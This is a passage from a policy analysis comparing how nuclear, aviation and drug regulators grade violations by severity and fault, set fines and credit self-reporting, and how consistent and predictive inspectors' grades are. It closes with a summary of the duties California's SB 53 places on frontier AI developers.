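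The proposed fines in all three cases were small for a company of Boeing's size. The FAA's other measures after the door plug accident probably cost Boeing much more. The agency grounded the MAX 9 for two weeks and limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, a limit that was still in force when the FAA proposed the 2025 fines.

### European level 1 and level 2 findings

European aviation authorities grade a company's lapses by their seriousness and effect on safety, without a separate scale for fault. Under the EU's air operations regulation (Regulation 965/2012), a level 1 finding is a significant breach that lowers safety or seriously endangers a flight. A level 2 finding is a less serious breach that could lower safety or endanger a flight.

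Four failures are level 1 automatically:

- refusing the authority access to the company's facilities during normal working hours after two written requests
- obtaining or keeping a certificate by submitting falsified documents
- malpractice or fraudulent use of the certificate
- having no accountable manager, the executive responsible for ensuring that the company can pay for and carry out its work safely.

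A level 1 finding requires the authority to act immediately to prohibit or limit the company's activities, and it may suspend or revoke the certificate. After a level 2 finding, the company initially has up to three months, normally, to correct the problem. If it does not produce an acceptable plan or complete the work in time, the authority raises the finding to level 1.

The European grade for a missed airline inspection depends mainly on the lapse's significance for safety, regardless of whether the mechanic forgot or did not care. Fault matters in the violations that are graded automatically, particularly falsification and fraud. Europe and the United States both put refusing access in the top grade, because an authority that cannot enter a building cannot grade anything inside it. The European grades mainly determine how quickly the authority and the company must act, while national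 law largely determines fines.

### Wilfulness at the NRC

The NRC factors fault directly into the severity level. It calls a violation wilful if somebody acted deliberately or with "careless disregard", for example by suspecting that a rule might apply and going ahead without checking. Careless disregard is closer to recklessness than to the FAA's "careless" category. The NRC does not treat an ordinary mistake as wilful.

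Wilful violations are typically graded at least level III, so wilfulness raises the grade most for the least dangerous violations. If a worker skips a check on purpose, a violation that would have been minor can rise two grades, past level IV to level III. A violation that was already level III because of its consequences may stay there. Under the FAA's matrix, by contrast, recklessness or intent always moves the penalty up by one range, whatever the severity level.

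The NRC also holds companies responsible for what their employees and contractors do. A nuclear plant can therefore receive a level III violation for a single worker's deliberate shortcut, even if the managers knew nothing about it. The worker's position in the company can affect the grade, however.

### Danger and blame

One argument for including fault in a grade is that penalties affect choices more than accidents. A manager deciding whether to skip an inspection to keep an aircraft in service can weigh the likely fine against the money saved. A mechanic who forgets an inspection isn't weighing anything, so a heavier penalty would do little beyond encouraging everyone to take more care, and it might encourage them to hide mistakes.

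The main objection to ranking by fault is that it measures blame rather than danger. An uninspected part is just as likely to fail whether the mechanic was lazy or made an honest mistake. Suppose an honest error in one airline's planning software doubles the inspection interval for 400 aircraft, while a mechanic at another airline falsifies one record. The software error is probably much more dangerous, but a regulator that ranked by blame would inspect the second airline first.

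Fault is also harder to establish than a missing record. To prove that somebody falsified an electronic signature, FAA investigators may need system logs and witness statements. They have limited time to gather this evidence, because the agency generally has to begin a punitive suspension within six months of the violation.

Defenders of fault-based grading can reply that an unreliable operator is itself a hazard. Suppose one mechanic forgets one inspection in 1,000, another skips one in 20 because inspections seem pointless, and one part in 100 is defective when its inspection falls due. The first mechanic will leave a defective part in service about once in every 100,000 inspections, and the second about once in every 2,000. If a regulator catches each of them missing one inspection, the two lapses were equally dangerous, but the second mechanic is 50 times as likely to leave a defective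 part in service at any future inspection.

A false signature also makes the original lapse more dangerous. A missed inspection that nobody has signed for will show up as overdue, and somebody may notice within days. If a mechanic has signed for it, the part will probably stay uninspected until the next inspection is due.

The NRC accepts a version of this reasoning for companies. Under the policy text that Wright approved in *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*, the agency can demand immediate action, including a shutdown, if a violation resulted from a failure of controls significant enough to cast doubt on the company's ability to protect the public.

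The reply is good, but it supports grading by reliability more than by blame. A mechanic who tries hard and still forgets one inspection in 20 is as dangerous as the indifferent one. The FAA can deal with this problem separately by re-examining certificate holders and revoking the certificates of those who lack the necessary skill. Reliability is also hard to estimate from a single lapse. Intent is useful evidence because a person who skipped an inspection on principle will probably do it again, but how often they have done it before would be better evidence.

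The objection is weaker against the FAA than against the NRC, because the FAA bases its severity levels mostly on the type of violation and the foreseeable danger, and considers fault afterwards, when it sets the penalty. At the NRC, a level III violation may have been moderately dangerous, or it may have been a deliberate act that endangered nobody. Anyone comparing two plants by their severity levels would have to read the individual notices to find out which.

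## From grade to sanction: discovery, correction and repetition

At the NRC, a violation's grade sets the base fine. The company then pays nothing, the base fine or double, depending largely on who found the violation and how well the company corrected it.

The NRC considers fines for violations at levels I, II and III. It does not normally fine a reactor licensee for a violation graded by colour unless it had actual safety consequences. Most fines against reactor licensees therefore come from traditional enforcement cases, such as giving false information or deliberately taking shortcuts.

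### The NRC's four questions

Under the policy text that Wright approved, NRC staff work through four questions in order:

1. Has the company had other escalated enforcement action recently?
2. Does it deserve credit for finding the problem?
3. Did it correct the problem promptly and comprehensively?
4. Do the circumstances justify a higher or lower fine?

"Escalated" action includes any notice for a violation at level III or above, any notice for a finding worse than green, and any fine. The NRC looks back over two years or the period between the last two inspections, whichever is longer. Earlier action counts even if it concerned a different kind of work. If the company had no escalated action in that period and the new violation is a non-wilful level III, staff skip the second question and consider only the correction.

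In all other cases, NRC staff consider how the problem was discovered. A company that finds a problem before it causes an event normally gets credit, even if it missed earlier chances to find it. The company has to tell the NRC about its efforts, because staff will not investigate the matter for it. If an inspector found the problem, staff ask whether the company could reasonably have found it sooner. It probably could have if the inspector noticed a valve in the wrong position while walking through the plant. If the problem was too obscure for the company to have reasonably found it sooner, the company can get credit for identification even though the NRC found it.

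Problems revealed by an event are harder to classify. Suppose a plant reviews the quarterly readings from its workers' radiation badges. If the readings show inadequate monitoring, the NRC normally treats the company as having found the problem. If they show that a worker exceeded the dose limit, the NRC calls this an event. Credit then depends on how easy the problem was to discover, whether the company was looking for it, how hard it worked to find the cause, and whether it had missed earlier warnings.

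NRC staff assess the correction in every case, and a company whose correction falls short always pays at least the base fine. Staff measure promptness from the day the company first became aware of the problem. To count as comprehensive, the correction must also prevent other violations with similar causes, including at any of the company's other sites where the same failure could occur. In practice, the NRC considers whether it had to direct the company's attention to the wider problem. If a company has fixed only the specific fault by the time of its enforcement conference, and officials have to point out substantial further work, it will probably lose credit for its correction.

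Finally, staff can raise or lower the fine at their discretion. They can even fine a company that earned both credits, if a zero fine would not reflect the safety significance of the case.

### The sums for a power reactor

The NRC sets a starting amount for each type of licensee and multiplies it by 100% for level I, 80% for level II or 50% for level III. Its August 2025 policy sets this amount at $360,000 for power reactors and $36,000 for companies that do industrial radiography, which uses radioactive sources to look for flaws in metal. The draft that Wright approved contains an older figure of $350,000 for reactors and $35,000 for radiographers, but later fines fit the higher amounts. In October 2026, for example, the agency proposed a $36,000 fine for a radiography company, according to *NRC Proposes $36,000 Civil Penalty Against Acuren Inspection* (2026).

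The law caps the fine for each violation at $372,240 per day. The NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) confirms that this limit did not rise in 2026. The NRC's table is supposed to round the legal maximum down to the nearest $10,000, which would now give $370,000 for a reactor. The revision history on the NRC's *Enforcement Policy* (2025) page lists January 2024 as the last adjustment to the amounts, which probably explains why the table's figure is different.

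With the $360,000 figure, the normal results for one violation at a power reactor are:

| Grade | Credit for both discovery and correction | Credit for only one | Credit for neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level I | $0 | $360,000 | $720,000, reduced to the cap of $372,240 |
| Level II | $0 | $288,000 | $576,000, reduced to the cap of $372,240 |
| Level III | $0 | $180,000 | $360,000 |

For a first, non-wilful level III violation, the normal result is $0 if the correction was good and $180,000 if it was not.

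Because of the cap, a company that runs a reactor and earns neither credit pays $360,000 for a level III violation and only $12,240 more for a level I. A company that earns both credits normally pays no fine, whatever the severity level. The level therefore makes a substantial difference only to companies that earn just one credit, unless the NRC uses its discretion or fines the company for more than one day.

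Suppose a plant makes an honest mistake in a test report, and the NRC relies on the report before anyone notices. The correct figures would have led to a substantial inquiry, so the violation is level III. The plant has had no escalated action in the past two years. If it corrects the report and checks its other reports for the same mistake, it receives a notice of violation and no fine. If it corrects only that report, and the NRC has to press it to check the others, the fine is $180,000.

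Eight months later, an inspector finds another level III violation at the same plant, a security lapse that guards had walked past every day. It is unrelated to the test reports, but because of the earlier notice, the regulator's staff now consider who found the problem. The plant gets no credit for discovery, so it will pay $180,000 if its correction is thorough and $360,000 if it is not.

In practice, level III violations often bring no fine. The NRC's *2026 Materials Actions* (2026) covers users of radioactive materials, such as hospitals and testing firms, and lists seven level III cases between January and early June. Six ended with a notice alone, including one against a Virginia hospital that had no properly approved radiation safety officer for about seven months. The seventh brought a proposed $9,000 fine for a medical centre in Puerto Rico, half the $18,000 starting amount for a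 small medical user.

Some fines are designed to remove the profit from a violation. Disposing of a radioactive source properly is expensive, so a company might save money by abandoning it. The NRC sets its fines for lost or abandoned sources at roughly three times the average cost of disposal. A company that did not recover the source promptly usually gets no credit for correcting the violation.

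### Fines for each day

The NRC can treat each day of a continuing violation of at least level III as a separate violation if the company knew about it and had a clear opportunity to prevent, find and correct it, but failed to. Staff consider how dangerous the violation was, how long it lasted, whether it was wilful or repeated, how far managers were to blame, and how the company responded once it understood the problem. Staff must consult the commissioners before proposing daily fines.

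The company pays the ordinary fine for the first day, and the NRC then chooses an amount for some or all of the remaining days. If a reactor knowingly left a level III violation uncorrected for 30 days and the first day's fine was $180,000, the most it could pay would be:

$180,000 + (29 × $372,240) = $10,974,960

The daily amount can be much lower than the legal maximum. At $20,000 a day, the total would be $760,000. Daily fines let the NRC far exceed the figures in its table, but it then decides the amount case by case, so a company would find the fine hard to predict.

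### Noncited violations

Most lapses at level IV or green never reach this stage. The NRC normally records them in an inspection report as "noncited" violations, which carry no formal enforcement action and require no written reply. A formal notice of violation usually requires the company to explain in writing why the violation happened, what it has done and will do to correct it, and when it will fully comply.

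The conditions depend on whether the company has a corrective action programme (a system for recording, investigating and fixing problems) that the NRC has inspected and accepted. A company with an accepted programme must enter the violation in it and restore compliance within a reasonable time, and the violation must not be wilful. A company without one must also have found the violation itself; if the NRC found it, the company will normally receive a formal notice.

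The NRC normally cites wilful violations, but it can leave one uncited if a junior employee acted without managers' involvement and the company found the violation, promptly told the agency and took action strong enough to deter other staff. The director of the NRC's enforcement office must approve each exception. The exception reduces the risk that a company will hide one worker's misconduct to avoid a citation.

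Who discovers a lapse can affect the sanction, as shown by a case at Curium, which makes radioactive drugs in Noblesville, Indiana. The factory had an unplanned contamination event on 28 July 2026. According to a letter the NRC (2026) sent the company on 22 October, Curium did not contact the agency within 24 hours of discovering the contamination, and did not send a written report within 30 days of its initial report. The NRC received the written report on 18 September. It graded both lapses level IV but cited them in a formal notice "because the inspector identified them". If Curium had found and corrected the lapses itself, the grade could have stayed the same, but the NRC would normally not have cited them.

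A missed 24-hour report is normally level III, but the NRC's leniency towards late reports may explain why these were graded level IV. The difference mattered because in December 2025 the NRC (2025) had proposed a $72,000 fine after two employees at the same Curium factory received radiation doses above the legal limit. With that history, a level III grade would have required NRC staff to consider who discovered the violations, and Curium would probably have paid at least the base fine however well it responded.

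### When a violation counts as a repeat

The NRC uses a company's history in two ways. When it sets a fine, it reviews escalated action against the company over the past two years, whatever the subject, so an earlier security violation can affect the fine for a false report. It also considers whether a violation is "repetitive", which applies only if the company could reasonably have prevented it by properly correcting an earlier one, normally from the same two-year period.

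Suppose a plant misses a pump test because its scheduling software dropped the entry, and managers respond by retraining the technician. Six months later, the plant misses a valve test for the same reason. The second lapse is repetitive, although it involves different equipment, because a good investigation of the first would have found the software fault. If the plant had missed the valve test because a technician misread a label, the lapse would probably not be repetitive.

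If the NRC discovers a repeat of a level IV violation, it can issue a formal notice instead of leaving the violation noncited. A company with an accepted programme can avoid the notice if it finds the repeat itself, which gives it a reason to check whether its corrections worked. The rule on repeats does not apply to green findings at reactors, so a plant can repeat a green violation after a poor correction and still avoid a citation if it meets the other conditions. The NRC's rules therefore do little about a plant that keeps committing small lapses and promising to fix them, unless the lapses eventually lead to a more serious finding.

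### Broken promises that were not legally binding

Companies also make commitments to the NRC that go beyond their legal obligations. A company might promise in a letter to inspect a backup generator every year when its licence requires an inspection only every two years. If it skips a year, it has not broken a legal requirement, so the NRC cannot issue a notice of violation but can send a notice of deviation. This asks the company to explain in writing how it has corrected the problem or plans to, and by when.

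The NRC uses notices of nonconformance in the same way for contractors. If a supplier of safety valves, for example, fails to follow the quality programme required by its contract with a nuclear plant, but breaks no rule that applies to it directly, the NRC can ask for an explanation and for measures to prevent a repeat. If the supplier broke the contract deliberately, the NRC may cite it for a violation, because a separate NRC rule prohibits deliberate misconduct. Fault can therefore affect whether there is a violation, as well as how serious it is.

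Severity levels apply to violations of binding requirements, so neither kind of notice has one. The same form of letter could follow whether the broken commitment mattered a great deal or hardly at all. At reactors, NRC inspectors can still assign a colour to a failure to meet a self-imposed standard if the failure was more than minor. The NRC can also make a commitment binding by putting it in an order, after which a further breach is an ordinary violation.

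### Disclosure in aviation and follow-up in drug factories

The FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program asks more of a company than the NRC does. An airline must report a violation promptly after discovering it and before the FAA learns of it another way. The violation must be inadvertent and must not cast doubt on whether the airline is qualified to hold its certificate. The airline must also stop the violation immediately and agree with the agency on a lasting correction. If the case meets all these conditions, the FAA will ordinarily close it without a fine.

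Under the FAA's rule, an airline loses its protection if an inspector finds the problem first, so it has a reason to move quickly. The NRC's rule is more complicated, but it is more generous to a company that was trying to comply and missed something obscure. The NRC can give credit for discovery even after its own inspector finds the problem, and even for a wilful violation.

Australia's drug regulator, the TGA, can upgrade a deficiency's classification if the manufacturer has not corrected it by the time of a follow-up inspection. A missing procedure that inspectors first classed as "other" could therefore become a major deficiency without becoming any more dangerous. There is a reasonable case for this, because inspectors now know that managers were told about the missing procedure and did nothing, which is evidence that other problems will go uncorrected too. But somebody reading the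 second grade cannot tell how much of it reflects the original danger. The NRC mostly avoids this problem by leaving the grade alone and changing the fine.

### Does credit buy information or leniency?

The main argument for credit is that companies know far more about their own lapses than regulators do. Suppose a company finds a level III violation at its reactor, in circumstances where the NRC would consider who found it, and there is a 10% chance that an inspector would otherwise find it. If the company corrects the problem well but gets no credit for disclosing it, the fine is $180,000. The expected fine for staying silent is 10% of that, or $18,000. With credit, the company can disclose the violation and pay no fine. This calculation leaves out the much heavier penalties for deliberate concealment, which also discourage silence, but those penalties work only if somebody discovers the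 concealment.

Critics can reply that the same arithmetic makes violations cheaper. A company that finds and corrects its own violations can normally expect no fine, however many it commits, and the NRC gives credit for discovery even to a company that missed earlier chances to find the problem. The NRC's discretion is the main safeguard against a company that relies on these rules to avoid fines.

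The Southwest Airlines case supports both sides. In March 2007, the airline told the FAA that it had missed mandatory inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 Boeing 737s. The aircraft had made nearly 60,000 flights over the previous nine months, and the FAA had not stopped them. Later inspections found cracks in six of the aircraft, so the disclosure had revealed a real danger. But Southwest flew the aircraft another 1,451 times over about a week after disclosing the problem, and an FAA supervisor allowed this while accepting the disclosure. In 2008, after FAA inspectors had complained, the agency proposed a $10.2 million fine, which the airline settled for $7.5 million. The programme's rules already required an immediate end to the violation, so the main failure was in how the FAA applied them.

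The argument about information also fits the NRC's rules only partly. For a first, non-wilful level III violation, staff do not consider who found the problem, so a company that reports its own violation and one that an inspector catches can both avoid a fine. A reactor with an accepted corrective action programme also does not need to find its own green violations to keep them uncited. In these cases the NRC rewards correction, which is easier to defend because the agency can check whether a company has fixed a problem but cannot count the lapses that companies never disclosed.

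The NRC sometimes agrees to drop a sanction entirely in exchange for a better correction. In 2026, it inspected a nuclear fuel factory that TRISO-X is building in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. According to Headwaters Wire's *NRC order makes TRISO-X weld corrective actions binding at Oak Ridge site* (2026), the company had approved welding processes that produced welds smaller than the construction code required, and some welds had not received required inspections for periods between late January and March. After two mediation sessions, the NRC agreed not to issue a notice of violation or a fine.

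In return, TRISO-X accepted a legally binding order in October. It had 30 days to show that the existing welds met the code, except for any it chose to rework or replace. If the NRC is not satisfied, the company must repair, replace or redesign all of those welds within six months. It also agreed to training, an outside comparison of its practices and a public presentation on what it had learned. The NRC says in its July 2026 enforcement manual that it expects settlements to bring more comprehensive corrections than ordinary enforcement.

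This deal was probably good for safety. At level III, the base fine for a fuel factory is $45,000 or $90,000, depending on the material it is licensed to hold, and replacing structural welds could easily cost more. But the deal made the public record less useful, because without a notice of violation there is no severity level to compare with the levels given to other companies that skipped an inspection.

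## How consistent and accurate the grades are

A grade is useful only if it depends on the breach rather than on who assessed it, and if sites with bad grades are more likely to have trouble. There is fairly good evidence that inspectors and regional offices grade similar breaches differently, but much less on whether the grades predict harm.

### Most grades are low

The NRC took 73 escalated actions in 2024, according to its *Enforcement Program Annual Report*. Fifty-four were notices without a fine, 14 came with proposed fines totalling $188,000, and five were orders. In 2025 it took 71, including 56 notices without a fine and 12 with fines totalling $203,400, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions*. The NRC proposed no fines against reactor operators in either year.

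Escalated actions are a small fraction of the total. The NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* counts violations at power reactors by grade for each fiscal year, which ends in September.

| Fiscal year | Level IV or green | Level III | White | Level I or II, yellow or red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 422 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 2024 | 457 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2025 | 364 | 2 | 7 | 0 |

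The table leaves out a few security violations graded above green, because the NRC keeps their colours secret. In 2025, about 98% of the violations had the lowest grade. One of that year's white findings concerned Hope Creek in New Jersey, where the operator failed to promptly find and correct a water leak into the lubricating oil of an emergency diesel generator. The NRC issued no red findings from 2013 to 2024. It also sorts reactors into five performance categories, and for 2025 it put 90 of the 95 in the best category and the other five in the second, NucNet reports.

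The NRC regards the large share of notices without fines as a good sign, because it believes this shows that most companies find and correct their own violations. The figures are weak evidence for that, because under the NRC's rules many violations bring no fine regardless of who finds them. In 2024, 13 of the 54 notices went to individuals rather than companies.

European drug inspectors also give mostly low grades. The European Medicines Agency's *Good Manufacturing Practice* (2007) analysed 435 inspections between 1995 and 2005, most of them at factories outside Europe. Inspectors recorded 9,465 deficiencies, or about 22 per inspection. They graded 193 (2%) as critical, 989 (10%) as major and 8,283 (88%) as other.

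The agency warns that the "other" deficiencies, which make up the 88%, are "not necessarily of a minor nature" and are essentially unclassified. The figures are also old, from a time when "critical" meant a risk of harm to patients or animals. The 2019 PIC/S definition also covers falsification, so a count made today could put more false records in the top grade.

### Differences between nuclear regions

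When nearly all grades are the same, a high rate of agreement between inspectors means little. If two inspectors each gave 98% of violations the lowest grade and chose the rest at random, they would still agree about 96% of the time:

0.98² + 0.02² ≈ 0.96

Tests of consistency therefore have to look at borderline cases, or at how many violations different inspectors record in the first place.

The Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Power* (2013) took the second approach, comparing the NRC's four regional offices, which do most of the inspecting. From 2000 to 2012, the West recorded 153.6 lower-level violations per reactor and the Southeast 57.1, according to an Associated Press story on the audit, CBS News' *Nuclear plant safety reports show wildly varying results*. The table shows these totals as yearly averages beside the NRC's more recent figures, which may not count exactly the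 same things.

| NRC region | Lower-level violations per reactor per year, 2000–2012 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| West (IV) | 11.8 | 7.1 | 11.1 |
| Midwest (III) | 10.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Northeast (I) | 7.4 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| Southeast (II) | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.9 |

Western plants could have been worse run. NRC officials offered other explanations, including the age of the reactors and the hours spent on inspection, but GAO found the data did not support them. For instance, the region with the most lower-level findings had the fewest inspection hours. GAO thought shared ownership might help plants in the Southeast, where companies with several sites could spread resources between them. It concluded that without a proper analysis the NRC could not know whether its regions were applying the rules consistently.

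Part of the gap may come from counting violations per reactor. A badly written procedure might produce one violation whether a site has one reactor or three, which would make single-reactor sites look worse. The five sites with the most lower-level violations per reactor each had only one reactor.

In 2014, the NRC gave staff from headquarters and all four regions the same exercise, asking them to identify performance deficiencies and judge their significance. Because everyone assessed the same material, differences between plants could not explain any disagreements. According to GAO, the NRC's analysis confirmed that the regions were applying some of the guidance differently and suggested standard training and changes to procedures. GAO does not report how often the participants disagreed, so the size of the problem is unclear.

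Ten years later, violation rates in three of the regions had become similar, but the West still recorded more than twice as many violations per reactor as the Southeast. It is too early to know whether the NRC's 2026 screening criteria have narrowed the gap.

GAO found smaller regional differences for escalated findings. The NRC attributes this to closer review, which is plausible. But only about 2% of findings were escalated, roughly 220 across the country in 13 years. With about four a year in each region, even a substantial difference in strictness could be hard to distinguish from chance.

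### Differences between drug inspectors

*Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, a 2007 draft by Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, compares individual FDA inspectors of drug factories. It covers 14,162 inspections of 3,753 factories by 783 investigators between 1990 and 2003. It estimates the probability that an inspection would end in the worst grade, "official action indicated", after adjusting for the factory's products, size and previous grade, and the reason for the visit.

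Grades depended heavily on who carried out the inspection. About 18% of the individually assessed investigators differed from the average by more than chance would readily explain. Inspections by this group were on average 17 percentage points more likely to end in the worst grade, and for the strictest investigator the difference was 44 points. The draft cites earlier work by the economist Jonathan Feinstein, who found similar variation among NRC inspectors.

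An investigator's recent practice and training also affected the grade. An investigator who had done ten inspections in the past year was 20 points more likely to reach the worst grade than one who had done five. Experience from the year before that had little effect. Investigators who had taken a course on sterilisation were 26 points more likely to reach the worst grade, while those who had taken one on active ingredients were 33 points less likely.

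The apparent effects of training and experience could instead arise because the FDA sends its strictest or busiest investigators to the worst factories. Macher and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing inspections of the same factory, using the most frequently inspected factories, and the effects largely remained. Their exact figures still need caution. Fewer than 10% of inspections now end in an unacceptable grade, so a training course could not lower the probability of that grade by 33 percentage points at a typical factory today.

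The study also cannot separate differences in what investigators notice from differences in how serious they judge the same problem to be. The effect of recent practice points towards the first, and Macher and colleagues interpret it that way.

The FDA's review process can correct inconsistent grading, because reviewers can apply one standard to everything in the file, but it cannot correct for problems the investigator missed, such as a contaminated pipe. *Who Decides if my FDA Inspection is Classified OAI?* (Redica, 2022) reports how FDA officials described the process at a conference that year. The investigator collects evidence and makes an initial recommendation. Compliance officers, technical specialists and managers then consider it along with the company's reply, its history and the risk to patients, and they advise an office director before the final decision.

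Inconsistent grades can affect how companies behave. Manufacturers and FDA investigators both told Macher and colleagues that factories were reluctant to improve their processes. A factory that changes nothing can argue that the last investigator accepted its methods, but if it installs better equipment, the next investigator may object.

These studies are hard to apply to aviation. The FAA's lawyers have less room to disagree because they start from fixed severity levels. The larger risk of inconsistency comes earlier, when field staff choose between compliance action and a referral to the lawyers. Statistics on fines and suspensions cannot measure how consistently staff make that choice, because they leave out everyone who was retrained instead. A convincing audit would have to compare similar lapses across FAA offices, including lapses that were never referred to a lawyer.

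### Do bad grades predict trouble?

Even if inspectors agreed on every grade, the grades could still be inaccurate. The most direct test of this comes from medical devices rather than drugs, though the FDA uses the same three grades for both. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) followed device factories over seven years to see whether those with worse inspection results later had more recalls.

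FDA inspection grades were "highly predictive" of recalls when an investigator visited a factory for the first time and much less so on later visits, Ball said in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017). The risk of a recall also rose when the same investigator kept returning, whatever grade the factory received. It was 21% higher at the second visit and 57% higher after the third, according to Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?*. The 57% figure rests on limited data, since only 285 of the 4,767 inspections were an investigator's third or later visit to the same site.

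Ball's explanation is that investigators become complacent. A study of restaurant inspections in Florida supports this. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than inspectors on their second visit. Some of the difference arose because inspectors vary in strictness, and some because newcomers looked with fresh eyes. Rotating inspectors is an inexpensive remedy, but it loses what an experienced inspector knows about a site.

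Recalls are an imperfect measure of whether a grade was right. Macher and colleagues note that a voluntary recall is among the most common results of the FDA's worst grade for drugs. If the same is true of devices, some bad grades may appear to predict recalls only because they caused them. An accurate bad grade can also look like a false alarm if it prompts the company to fix its factory before problems occur.

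Other research assumes that the grades are accurate. For example, *Scale and Capacity Limits in Decentralized FDA Food-Safety Enforcement* (2026) uses the worst FDA grade as its measure of serious non-compliance at food businesses. The assumption may be reasonable, but research that relies on it cannot show whether the grades are accurate.

Serious grades and serious accidents are both too rare at nuclear plants for a good statistical test of whether the grades predict accidents. Only five reactors were below the top category for 2025. If one top-category reactor in 100 has a serious event each year, and the risk is twice as high in the second category, five second-category reactors would have an average of one event in ten years instead of 0.5, which is too small a difference to confirm that the risk had doubled.

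The NRC assigned its best-known red findings, those at Davis-Besse, after workers had discovered the corrosion. The findings recorded a failure that had already happened, so they are not evidence that the grades predict failures.

GAO's counts give only a rough indication of whether many small violations foreshadow larger ones. Two plants, Kewaunee in Wisconsin and Perry in Ohio, were among the five worst for both lower-level and higher-level violations per reactor from 2000 to 2012, which gives the idea some support. However, three of the five worst plants for lower-level violations were in the West, while four of the five worst for higher-level ones were in the Midwest. If small violations were a reliable warning, more Western plants should have been among the worst for higher-level violations. The West's high count of lower-level violations probably reflects stricter recording, at least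 in part.

### Do grades drift downward?

Critics of the NRC believe the low grades partly result from the system. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists who once trained NRC staff, told the Associated Press that tolerating minor problems makes major ones more likely.

Settlements like the one with TRISO-X remove some serious cases from the count. In 2024, the NRC issued a level III notice to the operator of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia, where a senior technician had falsified radiation surveys. The same year, it settled through mediation a case in which Mistras Group faced an apparent violation for wilfully falsifying calibration certificates for test equipment used at nuclear plants. That violation therefore has no severity level. In 2025, the NRC made a similar agreement with the Quad Cities plant in Illinois over six apparent violations involving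 a valve in the wrong position.

Appeals can also push grades down, because a company has good reason to contest a grade that is too high and none to contest one that is too low. The NRC measures the quality of its enforcement partly by the share of disputed violations that it later withdraws, with a target of no more than half. This measure can show excessive severity but not excessive leniency. Formal disputes seem to have little effect, however. Companies disputed five violations in 2024, all of the lowest grade, and the NRC withdrew none. If staff do lower grades, they are more likely to do so earlier, while they are still discussing a preliminary grade with the company. The published totals do not show how often this happens.

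FDA reviewers of a factory's poor inspection results may also check whether action against the factory could cause a drug shortage, and the office director receives this information before deciding the grade. If shortages influence the grade as well as the sanction, a factory that makes a scarce drug could get a better grade than it deserves.

Risk models add another kind of uncertainty. The skipped pump test in the earlier example added an estimated 4.9 in a million to the annual risk of core damage, so it was graded white. If that estimate could be off by a factor of three either way, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.6 to about 15 in a million, and the top of that range would be graded yellow. This uncertainty need not lower grades on average, but it gives a company grounds to contest a grade, and the company usually knows its own plant better than the NRC does.

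Political pressure is the hardest influence to measure. The 2025 executive order required the NRC to revise its reactor oversight to "reduce unnecessary burdens". Level IV and green violations fell by 20% that fiscal year, before the new screening criteria took effect. In May 2025, the agency also made it easier for inspectors to drop low-risk issues when it was unclear whether a plant had broken a rule. But white findings rose from five to seven over the same period, and the fall in lesser violations may reflect better plant performance.

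The total number of violations also depends heavily on how much inspectors check. The NRC thinks lower-level violations per reactor rose after 2021 probably because inspectors returned to the plants in person after the pandemic and resumed checking full samples. If so, much of the rise came from increased inspection rather than worse plants. Similarly, a fall in the total after a cut in inspection hours might not mean that plants had improved.

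### The case for many low grades

Defenders of the system reply that most breaches are minor. *Associated Press's slanted interpretation of recent GAO report on US nuclear regulator*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, objects that the regional differences concerned green findings, which by definition have very low safety significance. If one office writes up a poorly maintained transformer and another only mentions it to the plant's managers, the public is not obviously less safe in the second region.

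That reply is fair as far as danger is concerned. It is weaker if small findings are supposed to show whether a plant follows its procedures, because a region that records fewer of these findings has less warning of a decline in compliance.

Defenders argue more convincingly that grades direct attention to the serious violations. At US reactors in 2025, nine of the 373 violations in the table were above the lowest grade, or about one in 41. In the European drug data, one deficiency in 49 was critical. If regulators published them all without grades, a manager or member of the public would have to read dozens of entries to find one that the inspectors considered serious. Raising the grades of ordinary lapses would cause much the same problem.

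The European data also suggest that the grades separate different kinds of problem. Documentation made up about 24% of all deficiencies but only 13% of critical ones, while potential contamination made up under 8% of all deficiencies and 19% of critical ones. A scheme based on harm to patients should produce this pattern. However, the pattern shows only that inspectors followed the definition, not that patients were harmed where inspectors expected.

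In the same data, 7.5% of deficiencies at European factories were graded critical, compared with 1.6% elsewhere. The European Medicines Agency says its inspections within Europe usually followed a specific concern about a product, and it takes the high figure as confirmation of those concerns. It may be right, but the inspectors knew about the concerns when they assigned the grades, which could have made them stricter. There were also only 35 inspections within Europe.

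Both sides would expect to see many low grades, so the totals cannot settle the argument. Regulators could find out who is right by having inspectors from other offices regrade a sample of closed cases, with the original grade and the company's name removed. If the new grades were higher about as often as they were lower, the original inspectors would merely have been inconsistent. If they were mostly higher, the critics would be right about drift. The sample would have to include plenty of cases with the lowest grade, because those get the least review.

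## What AI safety laws and frameworks say about severity

Nuclear and drug inspectors have written scales and thousands of past grades, so researchers can test how consistently the inspectors grade violations. Researchers can't yet run such a test for violations by AI developers. California's law on AI safety frameworks has no severity levels or table of examples, and no court appears to have applied it.

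### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which also have annual revenues above $500 million.

A legislative analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), sets out those duties. A large developer must:

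- write, publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks, meaning risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- publish a report no later than the release of each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and their results
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months
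- report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework.

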